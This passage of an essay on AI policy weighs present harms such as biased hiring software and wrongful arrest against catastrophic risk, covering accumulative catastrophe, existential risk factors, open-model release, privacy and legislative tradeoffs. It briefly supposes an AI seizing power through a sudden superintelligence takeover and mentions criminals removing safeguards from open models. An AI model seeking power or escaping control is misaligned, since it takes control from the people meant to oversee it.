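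This would take more than new instructions for inspectors. To find bias in a hiring program, they need records of who applied and who was hired. To measure an AI model's hacking ability, they need security specialists and an isolated laboratory. The laws may also cover different companies. California's 2025 law falls most heavily on the largest developers, but a small firm can sell discriminatory software. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that politicians may stop at something easy, such as an age limit for chatbots, which would do little to prevent catastrophe.

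### When smaller harms add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that the two concerns are not separate. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the second kind, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. An expert quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society".

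*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that present AI can worsen other existential risks. In a hypothetical case, an engineered disease has a 1% chance of ending civilisation this century if people trust health officials, and a 2% chance if AI-generated falsehoods have destroyed that trust. In the second scenario, AI would have added a percentage point to the risk without any machine seeking power.

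The mechanism is believable, but the doubling is a made-up figure, and nobody has measured the real one. The 2022 paper describes itself as a first step and calls for such estimates. Without them, almost any social problem, including bad schools and corrupt courts, could count as an existential risk factor, and the label would no longer help anyone set priorities.

The idea may also satisfy neither side. Someone who gives a machine takeover a 20% chance will still put it ahead of one extra percentage point of risk from disinformation. Someone who cares about Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest will say it was an injustice whether or not it weakened civilisation. Accumulative risk gives the camps a reason to read each other's work, but their priorities would still differ.

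### Where the priorities still conflict

Releasing an open model involves a tradeoff that no audit can remove. When a company publishes everything needed to run its model, universities and small firms no longer depend on a few corporations, which helps limit the concentration of power. But the company can't take the model back if criminals remove its safeguards and use it for hacking.

Preventing catastrophe also conflicts with protecting privacy. A company that wants to stop people from planning an attack with its chatbot has to monitor their conversations, perhaps keep records and sometimes inform the police. In April 2026, 63% of voters already thought that AI hurts privacy (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

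A pause in AI development helps mainly with future dangers. The pause Hendrycks proposed would leave existing models on sale, so a biased hiring program would keep rejecting applicants. A ban on facial recognition would address a present harm but would not slow the development of superintelligence.

The hardest choices may come in negotiations over a single law. Congress could offer compulsory tests for the most capable models in return for cancelling state laws on hiring software and children's chatbots. A campaigner who puts the risk of extinction at 20% might well accept that deal, while Gebru would almost certainly refuse it. If it passed, people would lose legal protection from present harms in exchange for measures against catastrophe, even if the public was as worried about present harms as before.
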